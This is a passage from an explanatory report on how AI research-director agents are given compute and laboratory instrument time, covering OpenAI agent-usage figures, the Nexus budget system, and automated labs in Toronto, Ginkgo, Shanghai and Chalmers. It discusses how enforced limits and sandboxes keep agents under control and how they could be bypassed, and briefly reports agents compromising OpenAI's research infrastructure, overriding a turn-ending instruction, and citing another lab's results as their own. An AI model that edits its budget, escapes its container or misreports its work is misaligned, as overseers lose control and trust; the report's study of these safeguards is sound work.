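The Virtual Lab's PI agent obtained an immunologist agent by specifying one, without the salary and contract a human technician would need. Dismissing an agent is just as easy. The Tokyo system stopped the slower proposer agents in each new batch once five proposals had come in, a practice that would soon drive applicants away from a human laboratory.

An extra agent may also contribute less than an extra person, because ten copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, as the Tokyo manager found, while a new colleague has a different education and different reading. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which about 95% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were duplicates. An AI that needs varied ideas from its agents has to use different models, different instructions or a list of forbidden ideas.

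Agents can also be wrong about which experiments they ran, a mistake human employees rarely make. In one Research City project, an agent looked through the list of jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. An agent may know its past work only from its notes and whatever records it can find, so a PI agent has to check where its workers' numbers came from.

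People are also a check on whoever directs them. A doctoral student who thinks an experiment is dangerous can refuse to do it, complain to the department or leave. An AI agent may object too, but the system's design determines whether the objection has any effect. In Research City a PI agent can decline a call, and in Tokyo the safety agent can block an experiment. These checks work only if the agent in charge can't remove them. If the Tokyo PI agent could rewrite the safety agent's instructions, it would also control the voltage limit.

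*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation, among both people and AI agents, as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability along with a task. In the Tokyo laboratory, the PI agent passed some authority to the experimentalist agent, which decided how to fix the drift. But neither agent could answer for the paper afterward, so accountability stayed with the people at the top, regardless of how many agents worked under them.

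The tools of the agents that a PI agent directs matter as much as its own, so looking only at the PI agent's permissions would underestimate what it can do. CosmoEvolve's PI agent can't run code, but it can assign a task to a student agent, which can pass the work to a coding agent that writes and runs programs. The Tokyo PI agent had no login to the supercomputer but still had work run on it.

Creating and redirecting agents is largely a way of using compute, although it resembles managing staff. A full Station run on one of the three tasks produced 7.5 to 9 million tokens (the word fragments AI companies use to measure and charge for text) and took 34 to 57 hours of experiments. Redirecting an agent also wastes the compute already used on the abandoned work.

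Suppose a laboratory gives a PI agent $500 of computing for the month. The PI agent has discretion within that limit and may spend it on two agents that work for weeks or on two hundred that work for an hour, without reducing what anyone else in the laboratory can use. If every new agent instead draws on an account that the whole laboratory shares, the PI agent can enlarge its own share by creating more agents, which in effect gives it authority to change limits. A cap on the number of agents would not fully solve this, since one agent that orders a large supercomputer job can cost more than a hundred that write proposals. CosmoEvolve and Research City both limit spending instead, in tokens and in dollars of computing.

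## Compute: how much is used and how limits are enforced

A dollar limit on computing can cover two different uses. The first is inference, which means running a trained model. An AI research director uses inference whenever it reads a log or plans an experiment, and AI companies usually measure it in tokens. The second is any experiment that itself needs compute. For example, testing whether a new network design recognizes images better than the old one requires training both networks. Researchers usually measure experiments in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for an hour.

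The compute an AI uses for its own reasoning can differ greatly from the compute its experiments use. An AI that directs a yeast laboratory may reason all day while its experiments use no GPUs. Another AI can write three lines of instructions for an experiment that occupies a thousand GPUs for a week.

### What OpenAI's researchers use to run agents

OpenAI publishes figures for the first kind of compute. They cover the coding agents its research staff use, and OpenAI values each token at the price an outside customer would pay.

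| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median use per researcher per day | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Heavy users, per day | Over $7,000 at the 90th percentile | Up to $23,000 |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |

The August figures come from OpenAI's September report. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the October median and runtime, and Udinmwen gives the $23,000 figure.

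Use has grown very fast. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) read OpenAI's chart as showing a median of about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) gives a rate consistent with the rise from $600 to $2,400 in about two months. Token use may have grown even faster than its dollar value. ITPro cites an index on which a million tokens cost over $2 in June and 99 cents in early September. If OpenAI's list prices fell as much, the fourfold rise in dollar value over the summer reflects roughly an eightfold rise in tokens.

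These are list prices, so they don't show what OpenAI pays to run its own models, as Mink pointed out in The Rundown AI. They overstate that cost. The figures also leave out the GPUs that run the experiments. If an agent starts a large training run, the figures include only the tokens it used to write the code and read the results.

Researchers also use agents unevenly, which the median doesn't show. In August, a tenth of them used at least $7,000 a day. Averaged over the whole research staff, that tenth's use alone comes to at least $700 per person, which is more than the median. OpenAI counts managers and the people who build research infrastructure as researchers.

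An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculated that the August figure of 3.1 means 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. Several agents often run at the same time, and the total includes agents that other agents started. By October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at the busiest point of an average day.

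An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total, so 3.1 agent-workdays do not equal the work of 3.1 extra people. People also contribute to many of the successes. OpenAI found that, over the six months before its September report, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

The figures also don't show how much compute an AI research director would need, because so little of this use went into high-level planning. An AI that only chose what to do next might need much less.

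### Two research programs and their GPU-hours

Two academic projects report how much compute their experiments used. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) of University College Dublin had one AI agent design an image-recognition network. Networks of this type normally compare different patches of an image with one another, but the researchers required the agent's design to compare channels instead. Channels are roughly maps of where each visual feature appears in the image.

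The agent worked for about ten weeks. It tested roughly a hundred ideas, one at a time, and submitted about 150 jobs to a shared computing cluster. The jobs used about 2,400 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 1.4 GPUs continuously. Half of the substantive runs took less than about two and a half hours, but the longest took six days.

The agent chose each hypothesis, wrote the code and decided which changes to keep. People set the question and the compute budget, and they changed the agent's instructions several times. Before the last phase they gave it five example directions, and it tried versions of all five.

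*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes Scientist World, a much broader program at Princeton University. Its agents turn published machine learning papers into tasks for other AI systems. They first reproduce a paper's main result, then write the rules and scoring so that another AI can try to beat the paper's method.

Each paper could use up to 70 GPU-hours, but the median paper used 0.4. The 1,000 papers together used 2,286 GPU-hours, a little less than the single project in Dublin. At most 32 can have reached the cap, since 33 would have needed 2,310 GPU-hours. Use was low partly because Lu and colleagues favored papers that took little compute to reproduce and let the agents shrink an experiment as long as it still tested the same idea.

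A cap so far above normal use barely affects an ordinary project, but it stops the rare one that would otherwise keep going. With it, nobody at Princeton had to guess in advance which of the 1,000 papers would need 40 GPU-hours.

### The price of one program

Lu and colleagues report both the tokens their agents used and the GPU-hours their experiments took, so the cost of each can be roughly estimated. The agents read about 51 billion tokens and wrote 231 million, which would cost about $51,000 at the 99 cents per million that ITPro cites. GPU prices depend on the chip and the contract, but at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the experiments would cost about $6,900.

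| | Thinking, at $0.99 per million tokens | Experiments, at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Median paper | $28 | $1.20 |
| All 1,000 papers | $51,000 | $6,900 |

Using one price for every token is crude because companies usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads, and they often discount text it has read before. The table also leaves out the 28,338 hours of CPU time the program used. But the tokens would still cost more than the GPUs at a fifth of the token price, and the two costs would be equal only if a GPU-hour cost about $22.

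In bigger experiments, GPUs cost more than tokens. A training run on 1,000 GPUs for a week uses 168,000 GPU-hours, or about $500,000 at the same assumed price, even if the agent uses few tokens to order it. A cap on tokens alone would not prevent such a run, and a cap on GPU-hours alone would leave most of the cost of a program like Scientist World unlimited.

### How Nexus handles a request

Scientist World enforces its GPU limits with Nexus, a software layer between the agents and the computers. For example, an agent with 30 GPU-hours left might want to train a network on four GPUs for up to six hours, which could use 24 GPU-hours.

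1. The agent writes a short file that asks for a job and gives the number of GPUs. It then ends its turn. It has no means of starting the job itself.
2. Nexus compares the request with the GPU-hours that remain, the number of GPUs the project may hold at once, the types of machine it may use and the longest time a job may run.
3. If the request breaks any of these limits, Nexus refuses it. The system returns a badly written request to the agent to fix. This one fits, so Nexus accepts it.
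4. A separate program, Hive, runs the job on any free machine of the right type. Quick tests go to their own machines and may last no more than an hour.
5. At set intervals during a long job, Nexus saves the latest logs and wakes the agent to look at them. The agent can let the job continue, cancel it or change its plan.
6. When the job ends, Nexus frees the GPUs, puts the results where the agent can read them and subtracts the GPU-hours used. If a machine fails partway, Hive starts the job again and the project doesn't pay for the lost work.

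Once a project has spent its budget, the agent gets a message to submit no more jobs and finish with what it has.

Under this system, the agent can use all its GPU-hours on one experiment or divide them among eighty. It has no authority to change the limits. People set the budget for each stage of the work, and the agent's file has no line for requesting more GPU-hours.

Nexus accepts or refuses an experiment based on whether it fits the budget, so it would accept a pointless experiment within the budget and refuse a valuable one that needs an extra GPU-hour. This rule is simple and predictable, but somebody who understands the research still has to choose the budget. A more flexible version could refer requests that exceed the budget to a person.

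### Why an instruction to be frugal is weaker

In Dublin, the agent's written instructions included the compute budget, and the agent checked each experiment against that budget before submitting the job. The instructions also limited it to one job at a time and prohibited it from training a network on the cluster's login computer. Safdar and Saadeldin don't list overspending among the problems they had to fix, so this may have worked well enough. But they had to add an instruction to stop the agent from checking the job queue itself instead of ending its turn.

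A written budget works only if the agent remembers it, adds up its compute use correctly and interprets the words as the author meant them. An agent that has lost track of its notes may start a job without counting the nine already running. An instruction to "be frugal" is even weaker than a numerical limit, because whether another run is wasteful depends on what it might reveal, and the agent proposing the run makes that judgment. Lu and colleagues conclude that an agent "should not be trusted to enforce its own compute budget" just because it has been told to be careful.

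Nexus cuts off the AI's compute when its budget runs out. This limit holds even if the AI forgets about it, miscalculates its usage or is dishonest, whereas an instruction to be frugal works only if the AI follows it.

A compute budget fails if the agent can edit its balance or get compute another way. Scientist World therefore runs each agent in a container, a closed software environment that holds the agent's workspace but hides the rest of the cluster's files. The agent also can't see the project's records or alter the program that checks its work. Without these barriers, an agent could in principle bypass Nexus by running a job directly on the cluster.

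A limit also applies only to the compute it counts. Nexus counts the compute that experiments use, while the agents' thinking goes through a different part of the system. If an agent reached the usage cap on one language model, that part deliberately switched it to another to keep the work moving. A cap on one model therefore didn't limit how much thinking the agents could do overall.

Something similar happened at OpenAI in August 2026, a few weeks after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI had restricted one group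 of models without reducing the total number of GPUs available, so researchers used most of the freed GPUs for other work.

### When nobody answers a review

The reviewer in Nexus is the same agent that asked for the job. If it doesn't reply in time, the job continues. Lu and colleagues chose this default so that a missing reply would not leave GPUs idle.

Suppose the four-GPU job goes wrong in its first hour and the first review comes after two hours. If the agent reads the logs at that review and cancels the job, the job will have used 8 GPU-hours. If the agent never responds to the review, the job may run for all six hours and use 24. It can't use more, because the time limit and the budget apply whether or not anyone responds.

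A human decision gate is a point where work stops until a person approves, rejects or redirects it, so the work stays paused if nobody responds. If the same job had such a gate after two hours and the principal investigator was asleep for the next eight, its four GPUs would stay reserved but idle that whole time. Those 32 GPU-hours are more than the whole job could have used.

Continuing by default is sensible when a mistake wastes only a known amount of computing. It would be a bad rule for an experiment that uses up the last of a patient's tissue sample, because the sample can't be replaced. A laboratory can combine continuing and stopping by default by letting a job run without a reply until it has used, say, 20 GPU-hours, and then stopping it until someone reviews it.

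### When more compute yields more discovery

In Lu and colleagues' tests, differences in the compute hours an attempt used explained essentially none of the variation in scores, and the number of turns the AI took explained about 2%. Leading models attempted ten of the finished tasks, with the same compute budget for each attempt. They beat the reproduced method in 84% of attempts when they started from the paper's method, and in 74% when they had to invent a method without seeing the paper's solution.

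A larger budget might still help. Lu and colleagues chose ten tasks that need little compute, and the rules generally prevented an AI from winning with a bigger model or more data. An agent may also use more compute because its first idea failed, which would hide any benefit from the extra runs. To measure the effect of compute, researchers would have to give the same model different budgets on the same task.

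The scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the quality of the research, as rated by another AI that could not see the scores. But part of that correlation was built in, because the ratings included how far the attempt improved the result and whether its new idea worked.

A second experiment is better evidence that ideas matter. Lu and colleagues trained a small language model to propose research ideas and had one much stronger model carry out all of them under identical conditions. A score of 0 matches the original paper, and 100 is the typical size of the leading models' differences from it. The small model's median idea scored 41 before training, 84 after training on examples of earlier research, and 106 after further training that rewarded ideas with good measured results. The test covered only ten papers, but the improvement came from choosing better experiments.

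The Dublin agent got about 80% of its total gain on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from one early idea, then tested dozens more with little progress. Results improved again after Safdar and Saadeldin gave it access to research papers and let it make deeper changes to the code. They changed several things at once in a single project, so it is unclear which change helped. Still, the agent already had compute during the plateau, and using more of it in the same way was not working.

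Part of the trouble was that the agent kept a change only if it improved on the best design so far. This rule discards any change that helps only in combination with another. With more GPU-hours, the agent could have tested more single changes, but it would still have rejected the ones that work only in combination. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest reserving part of the budget for bold ideas that may fail at first.

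More compute is likely to help when the right experiment is already known but is large. A network that works well on small images may do badly on large ones, and reasoning cannot fully replace the larger test. The Dublin agent's design did well on small benchmarks but fell short of the best existing networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The project's longest runs were full tests on ImageNet.

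Extra GPUs can also save time by running independent experiments at the same time. The Dublin agent couldn't do this because its instructions allowed only one job at a time. This limit made it easier to tell what each change had done, but it slowed the project.

At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The record coincided with greater use of agents, but the company's supply of compute had also grown a lot, so the figures can't separate the effects of the two. OpenAI expects that compute may limit research more as other bottlenecks shrink.

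### How far research labor can replace compute

Economists have tried to estimate from data how much faster a company's research would go if it had a hundred times as much research labor, most of it AI, but the same number of GPUs for experiments.

Economists describe the answer with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how strongly a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If σ is 2 and labor becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about 2% more labor per unit of compute. A common model of research output *Y* from compute *C* and labor *L*, with equal weights, is

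*Y* = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Start with one unit of each input, then multiply labor by 100 and leave compute alone. The result depends almost entirely on σ.

| σ | Research output with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no gain) |
| 0.5 | about 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2.6 | about 36 |

When σ is below 1, output cannot exceed a fixed ceiling, however much labor the company adds. With σ at 0.5 and these weights, the ceiling is 2.

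In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6, which means labor can replace compute quite easily, but their second model gave roughly zero, which means labor can't replace compute at all.

The models differ in how they count compute. The basic model uses the total available for research. The second divides that total by the size of the largest training runs of the time, assuming that useful experiments must be close to full scale. In that model, if the largest training runs come to need ten times as much compute, the same GPUs can run only a tenth as many useful experiments. So the dispute is largely about how much a researcher can learn from a small experiment.

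People who expect labor to replace compute argue that better researchers need fewer and smaller experiments, because they can catch a bug before a run starts, stop a bad run early or find a small test for an idea that would otherwise need a lot of compute. The small model trained at Princeton is some evidence for this, since its better ideas led to better results under the same conditions. People who expect compute to remain the bottleneck answer that some effects appear only in large models, and that ideas that look good on small benchmarks often fail at scale.

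The historical data can't settle this because they cover only four companies over ten years, and nearly all the labor was human. A formula with one fixed σ may also be wrong for very large changes. The first tenfold increase in labor might save a lot of compute by removing careless mistakes, while the next might save much less because few of those mistakes would be left.

In a survey at OpenAI, the median respondent of 101 said they would, in a hypothetical trade, give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI. This suggests that researchers believe agents can replace a good deal of human labor, but it doesn't show that agents or people can replace the GPUs that run experiments.

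The value of σ also affects how well a GPU limit controls an AI research director. If σ is near zero, the limit is powerful because the AI can't get past it even by starting a thousand more agents, but good research stops at the same point. If σ is well above 1, the limit holds back good research less, but a laboratory can't rely on it to slow the AI down unless it also limits how much the AI can think.

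## Instrument time in automated and cloud laboratories

Instrument time is harder to expand than compute. A laboratory can rent more GPUs within hours, but it may own only one mass spectrometer, which measures one sample at a time. A wasted run can also use up a sample that took days to prepare. An AI that directs physical experiments therefore has to share instruments with other people, and somebody has to enforce limits on its access.

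A group at the University of Toronto built such limits into its laboratory software and tested them on a real chemistry problem. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, describe an AI agent that chooses which samples to run on the group's liquid chromatography-mass spectrometry instrument. The instrument separates a mixture into its components, then identifies them by mass spectrometry. Each measurement begins with the injection of a tiny amount of one sample, so the group counts instrument time in injections.

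The researchers wanted to make an azo compound, a type of molecule common in dyes, by treating a simpler chemical with an oxidant. The wrong oxidant can use up the starting material and produce something else. The agent proposed testing six oxidant systems from the laboratory's stock at four doses each, and chemists reviewed the plan. With four controls, there were 28 samples, each in its own well on a plastic plate. The agent then had to find the well with the most product.

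### From a request to a run

Before a campaign starts, the agent drafts its limits from the researcher's instructions. The draft covers the objective, the wells the agent may measure, how to score them, the instrument method, the injection volume and the maximum number of injections. It appears in a shared chat room as a card that the researcher can approve or deny. One approval covers the whole campaign, so the agent doesn't have to ask before each run.

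The agent therefore drafts its own limits. This saves the researcher work, but a researcher in a hurry might approve a limit they would not have chosen themselves.

A separate switch, labeled "Agent execution", controls whether the agent may act on the laboratory by itself. The researcher can turn the switch off at any time, and the agent loses that permission before its next action.

Suppose the agent now wants to measure well E2. Its request has to pass checks in three places:

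- The agent process is the software around the AI model. It checks that execution is on, that nobody has pressed the emergency stop, and that the request fits the approved limits.
- The backend keeps the laboratory's records. It checks that the sample exists and belongs to the researcher's project, then opens a record for the result.
- The device service runs on the computer that controls the instrument. It reserves the instrument so that two jobs can't collide, compares the method with its own list of approved methods, and checks that the 20-run queue has room.

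If a check fails, the agent gets a message explaining why. If they all pass, E2 queues behind earlier jobs, and then the instrument runs it. A background program notices the new data, copies the file to the agent's workspace and wakes the agent, which interprets the result, records a score and picks the next well.

The agent can only request a run from the laboratory's software, which controls whether and when the run happens. The agent process and the device service run on separate computers and both check the method, so an unapproved method would run only if both checks failed.

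### Eight hours without a message

The researcher went as long as 8 hours and 27 minutes without sending a message, and in that time the agent submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results. If each injection had needed its own approval, the instrument would have been idle for most of those hours.

Over the whole campaign, the agent used 20 injections. The software refused or postponed 12 of its requests, all within the first 52 minutes.

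| Reason for the refusal | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The queue was full | 1 |
| The researcher had not enabled execution | 1 |

Most of these refusals prevented collisions and waste, such as using two injections on one well. Only the refusal over execution concerned permission. The agent had tried to run a sample before the researcher turned on the switch, and when the software blocked the run, the agent posted the request in the chat room for the researcher to review. No request used an unapproved method. The campaign is good evidence that the checks catch ordinary mistakes, but it didn't test them against an agent trying to get around them.

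The best well was E4, which held the highest dose of potassium permanganate. The next three oxidant systems produced at most about 8% as much. Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product, and the group later confirmed it by making a pure sample of the compound. Two of the mixtures contained hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, and used up nearly all the starting material while making little product. The agent would have ranked them far too high if it had measured only how much starting material had disappeared.

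### How 20 injections became 30

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign's record without a new approval card.

A person made this decision, so the AI gained no authority from it. But the limit the software enforced no longer matched the one on the card. Liu and colleagues consider this a limitation of their design, because anyone who relies on the approval process may not notice a change made outside it.

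The Toronto agent is not allowed to change the number in the record. If it could, the limit would barely constrain it, as with a compute budget. The laboratory could close much of the gap in its approval process by requiring a new card for every amendment and logging the old and new numbers.

The campaign used 20 injections, the original limit. The request to measure every well affected the agent more than the ten extra injections did. The agent could still choose the order of the wells and which ones to repeat, but it could no longer skip a well it judged not worth measuring.

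The limit also left out 12 of the project's 32 injections, because they didn't count toward the campaign. Eleven were from wells the agent had submitted one at a time before the approval, and the other was a run with plain solvent.

Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign. It is designed to block new runs and stop waking the agent while letting the current injection finish. Liu and colleagues also haven't tested a campaign that pauses itself when something goes wrong and waits for a person.

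### Choosing wells under a tighter limit

The agent measured every well, so the campaign couldn't show how effectively the agent chooses among them when injections are scarce. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the experiment 23 times with a simulated instrument, which returned the group's earlier real measurements for each well the agent picked.

| Injection limit | Replays that identified the best well | Chance that a random selection includes it |
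|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 of 6 | 4% or 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 to 28 | 14 of 14 | 29% to 100% |

The agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection. In a random order, that well would come up at injection 14.5 on average, the midpoint of 28 positions. The replays assumed 15 minutes per injection, so the difference is nearly two hours of instrument time. The agent's reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes per campaign for limits between 8 and 24.

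Random order is a weak baseline, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The plate was laid out in an obvious pattern, with one row for each oxidant system and the dose rising from left to right. Simply measuring the highest dose in each row first would have reached E4 within six injections. That rule could do badly on another plate, where a high dose might destroy the product. But the comparison with random order doesn't show that the agent chooses better than a simple rule or a standard optimization program.

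The size of the limit also changed how the agent searched. In the one replay with a limit of 28 injections, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in order and didn't reach the best well until its 21st injection, even though its instructions told it to minimize injections. A researcher who sets a generous limit to be safe may wait longer for the answer, although one replay is weak evidence.

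### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory

While the Toronto agent chose among 28 wells that people had already filled, GPT-5 decided what went into the wells in a much larger project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how the companies connected the model to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston. The model's goal was to cut the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of extracted cell contents instead of in living cells. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from the light.

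GPT-5 specified 78 mixtures for each 384-well plate, and the robots made four copies of each mixture. Before a run, software checked each design's layout, controls and volumes, and whether the ingredients were in stock. Some designs failed, so the team generated twice as many as it needed. Designs that passed could go to Ginkgo's robots as instructions. Ginkgo's staff had written all the robots' protocols, and GPT-5 could not change them.

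The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates across six rounds, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). GPT-5 designed 480 of those plates over six months, and only two of them had fundamental flaws. In one, the model tried to reduce a required ingredient to make room for others, and the wells held too much liquid. In the other, a unit conversion error left the wells with only glucose and ribose, which cannot make protein. Both designs had passed the software's checks, which were better at catching designs the robots couldn't run than designs that made no scientific sense.

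The cost of the protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram. This is the cost of a liter of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it produces. The previous best recipe, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, cost $1,676 per liter and produced about 2.4 grams. GPT-5's cheapest recipe produced 3.04 grams, which works out to about $1,283 per liter at $422 per gram. It was about 23% cheaper per liter and yielded 27% more protein. Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

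Only part of that saving came from GPT-5's choices. Most of the saving per liter came from the robots' standard protocol, which gave every reaction the same amounts of cell extract and DNA and used less of both than the earlier recipe. Those two ingredients make up more than 90% of the earlier recipe's cost. GPT-5 found other ingredients and concentrations that made more protein from less extract and DNA. The yield jumped in the fourth round, after GPT-5 gained web access, data analysis tools and a copy of the Stanford paper. Ginkgo had also improved the extract and the DNA just before that round, so nobody can say how much each change helped.

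The $422 figure comes from reactions that people ran by hand in test tubes. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same recipe made only 0.29 grams per liter, about a tenth as much as in the tubes, probably because the reaction gets less oxygen there. Other recipes did better in the plates, including one that made 0.72 grams per liter there and cost $430 per gram in tubes.

People also prepared the ingredients and loaded them onto the machines. GPT-5 noted in its laboratory notebook that copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40%. In response, staff changed several stock solutions, and typical variation on a plate fell to 17%. The model also proposed more than 20 new ingredients, and staff added those they could buy.

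In the first three rounds, a second language model acting as principal investigator scored the designs to help decide which ones to run. Some of the best recipes came from designs it had scored low, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring. A laboratory could easily put such a model in charge of allocating instrument time, assuming its judgments were useful, but in this case they may not have been.

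GPT-5 had no control over the machines' schedule. Its reactions normally stayed in an incubator for 20 hours, but sometimes for 30 when the cloud laboratory was busy. From the fourth round, the team gave the model the actual times so it could take them into account. The staff who loaded the machines could have halted the project by not loading the next plates.

### Agents that write the instrument code

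Agents can write the procedures themselves in AutoDNA, a molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version. *Nature* published the finished study in November 2026. The system coordinates more than 20 types of instruments, according to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong's AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026).

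A user states a goal in ordinary language, and a planning agent turns it into a procedure. Another agent reads the instruments' manuals and breaks each machine's functions into simple commands, which the builders call atomic services. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, has two commands, one to set the temperature and one to start. The agent then writes a program that combines these commands across robot arms, pipettes and measuring devices. Without the commands, it wrote only an outline that no machine could run.

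In one test, the user asked for a way to detect a DNA sequence in samples and set the threshold for a positive result. The agents planned three steps: mix, incubate and measure the glow. The program included a command for the robot arm to put lids on the tubes during incubation to prevent evaporation, although nobody had told the agents to do this. The agent also noticed and added a missing step to transfer the samples. Without it, the machines would have heated and measured empty wells.

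A second user request was to build DNA strands with the highest possible yield, and then to make the process faster. The agents tried two washing solutions, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of several ingredients. The yield of each step rose from 93% to 98%. A strand grows one letter at a time, so the losses multiply. After ten steps, 48% of the strands would be complete at the old yield (0.93¹⁰) and 82% at the new one (0.98¹⁰). When the agents shortened the reaction, the yield slipped, so they stopped there.

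AutoDNA's agents also schedule the instruments. If two users need the same heater, an agent can rewrite one program to use a free thermal cycler instead. The early version combined two similar DNA-building procedures and finished both in 399 minutes instead of 1,435. Because the agent scheduling a shared laboratory decides who waits, it has some authority over other people's work as well as its own user's. Rerouting a job to a free machine harms nobody, but if two urgent jobs needed the only sequencer, somebody would have to decide which experiment mattered more, not just which order was more efficient.

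The largest demonstration stored digital data in DNA and read it back correctly. The full cycle took 11,382 hardware operations, according to *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) in the newspaper *China Science Daily*. Approving each operation individually would have taken a person weeks, so approval has to cover either the whole procedure or a class of operations, as it does in Toronto.

It is less clear who could stop an AutoDNA experiment. The system tests its programs in a simulation before running them, which can catch a missing step but not a bad goal. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) reports that Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, worries that people who set up the operation are then "not in the loop". Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's builders, replied that the laboratory would need explicit steps for human authorization, a way to monitor and pause experiments,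 and other protections against misuse. This suggests that the published system lacked at least some of these controls.

### Eve and the cost of unnecessary runs

The system at Chalmers University of Technology, which uses the updated robot scientist Eve, had far more hypotheses than it could test. Brunnsåker and colleagues generated 1,933 by combining yeast databases with earlier measurements. For each amino acid it investigated, the system picked the hypothesis best supported by the data. Language model agents then designed the experiments and translated them into instructions for the robots.

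The paper covers nine hypotheses, each predicting how a nutrient or other compound would affect the yeast's resistance to some form of stress. In three cases, the resistance changed in the predicted direction. When an experiment with formic acid contradicted its prediction, the system used the data to rank other compounds that might protect the yeast. Its next test was limited to compounds the laboratory had in stock, so it tested the highest-ranked of those, aminoadipate, which partly restored growth.

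The system tested one hypothesis without using the robots. It predicted that the amino acid proline would make yeast less resistant to formic acid. Proline had already served as a control in another experiment, and the measurements in the database showed no such effect. An AI that can search old results well needs fewer new runs and so a smaller allocation of instrument time.

People defined the scope of the research and reviewed each proposed experiment for safety, so they could refuse one before it began. They also prepared stock solutions, occasionally carried plates from one machine to another, and moved scripts and data between computers that weren't on the same network.

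### Manual work in automated laboratories

The Toronto campaign involved the most manual work for its size. People measured out the reaction mixtures with handheld pipettes, left the plate on a shaker for 16 hours and filtered every sample through a pipette tip packed with a drying agent. The AI agent's instrument time depended on these steps, which it could not perform or observe. It later flagged two wells as possible failed transfers, and neither produced usable data.

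In Shanghai, people built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, restocked supplies and stepped in when equipment failed. According to Turner, they also interpreted some of the results. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* says that laboratory automation dates to the 1980s, yet most researchers still pipette by hand. Robots are better at repeating a transfer ten thousand times than at detecting that a solution has gone cloudy.

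Someone also has to check an automated laboratory's results. A 2023 paper reported that the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, had made dozens of new materials by itself. The paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims (Scientific American, *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*). A faster laboratory produces more results to check, so people may run out of time for checking before they run out of instrument time.

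These chores also give people many chances to stop an experiment, because a technician who has to load every plate can decline to load the next one. But a technician loading a rack of clear liquids usually can't tell whether the experiment is wise, and may not know what it is for. This kind of control disappears as the robots improve. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that better robotics could remove the plate transfers and that AI agents could eventually take over the safety review. A laboratory that relies on these chores for chances to stop an experiment will need a deliberate stop control before it automates them.

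### From approved runs to device control

The four designs gave the AI different kinds of access. An AI can pick from a menu of approved runs, use a programmable laboratory by specifying experiments that other software turns into machine instructions, or control devices directly by writing their commands.

| System | Who set the goal | Who could stop the work | What people did by hand | The AI's access |
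|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | The researcher | The researcher, with the switch or emergency stop | Prepared all the samples | A menu of approved runs |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | The two companies | Staff, by not loading plates | Prepared and loaded ingredients, ran the final tube tests | A programmable laboratory, with one fixed type of experiment |
| Chalmers | The research team | People who reviewed safety | Prepared solutions, moved some plates and files | A programmable laboratory, with review of each experiment |
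| AutoDNA | The user | Unclear; Chen says it needs a way to pause experiments | Prepared reagents, restocked, fixed failures | Close to direct control, through simple commands for each device |

AutoDNA's agents don't have completely direct access, because its commands still hide the motors and valves from them. The experimentalist agent in Tokyo's diamond laboratory also wrote control software for its instrument, within voltage and power limits that a separate safety agent checked.

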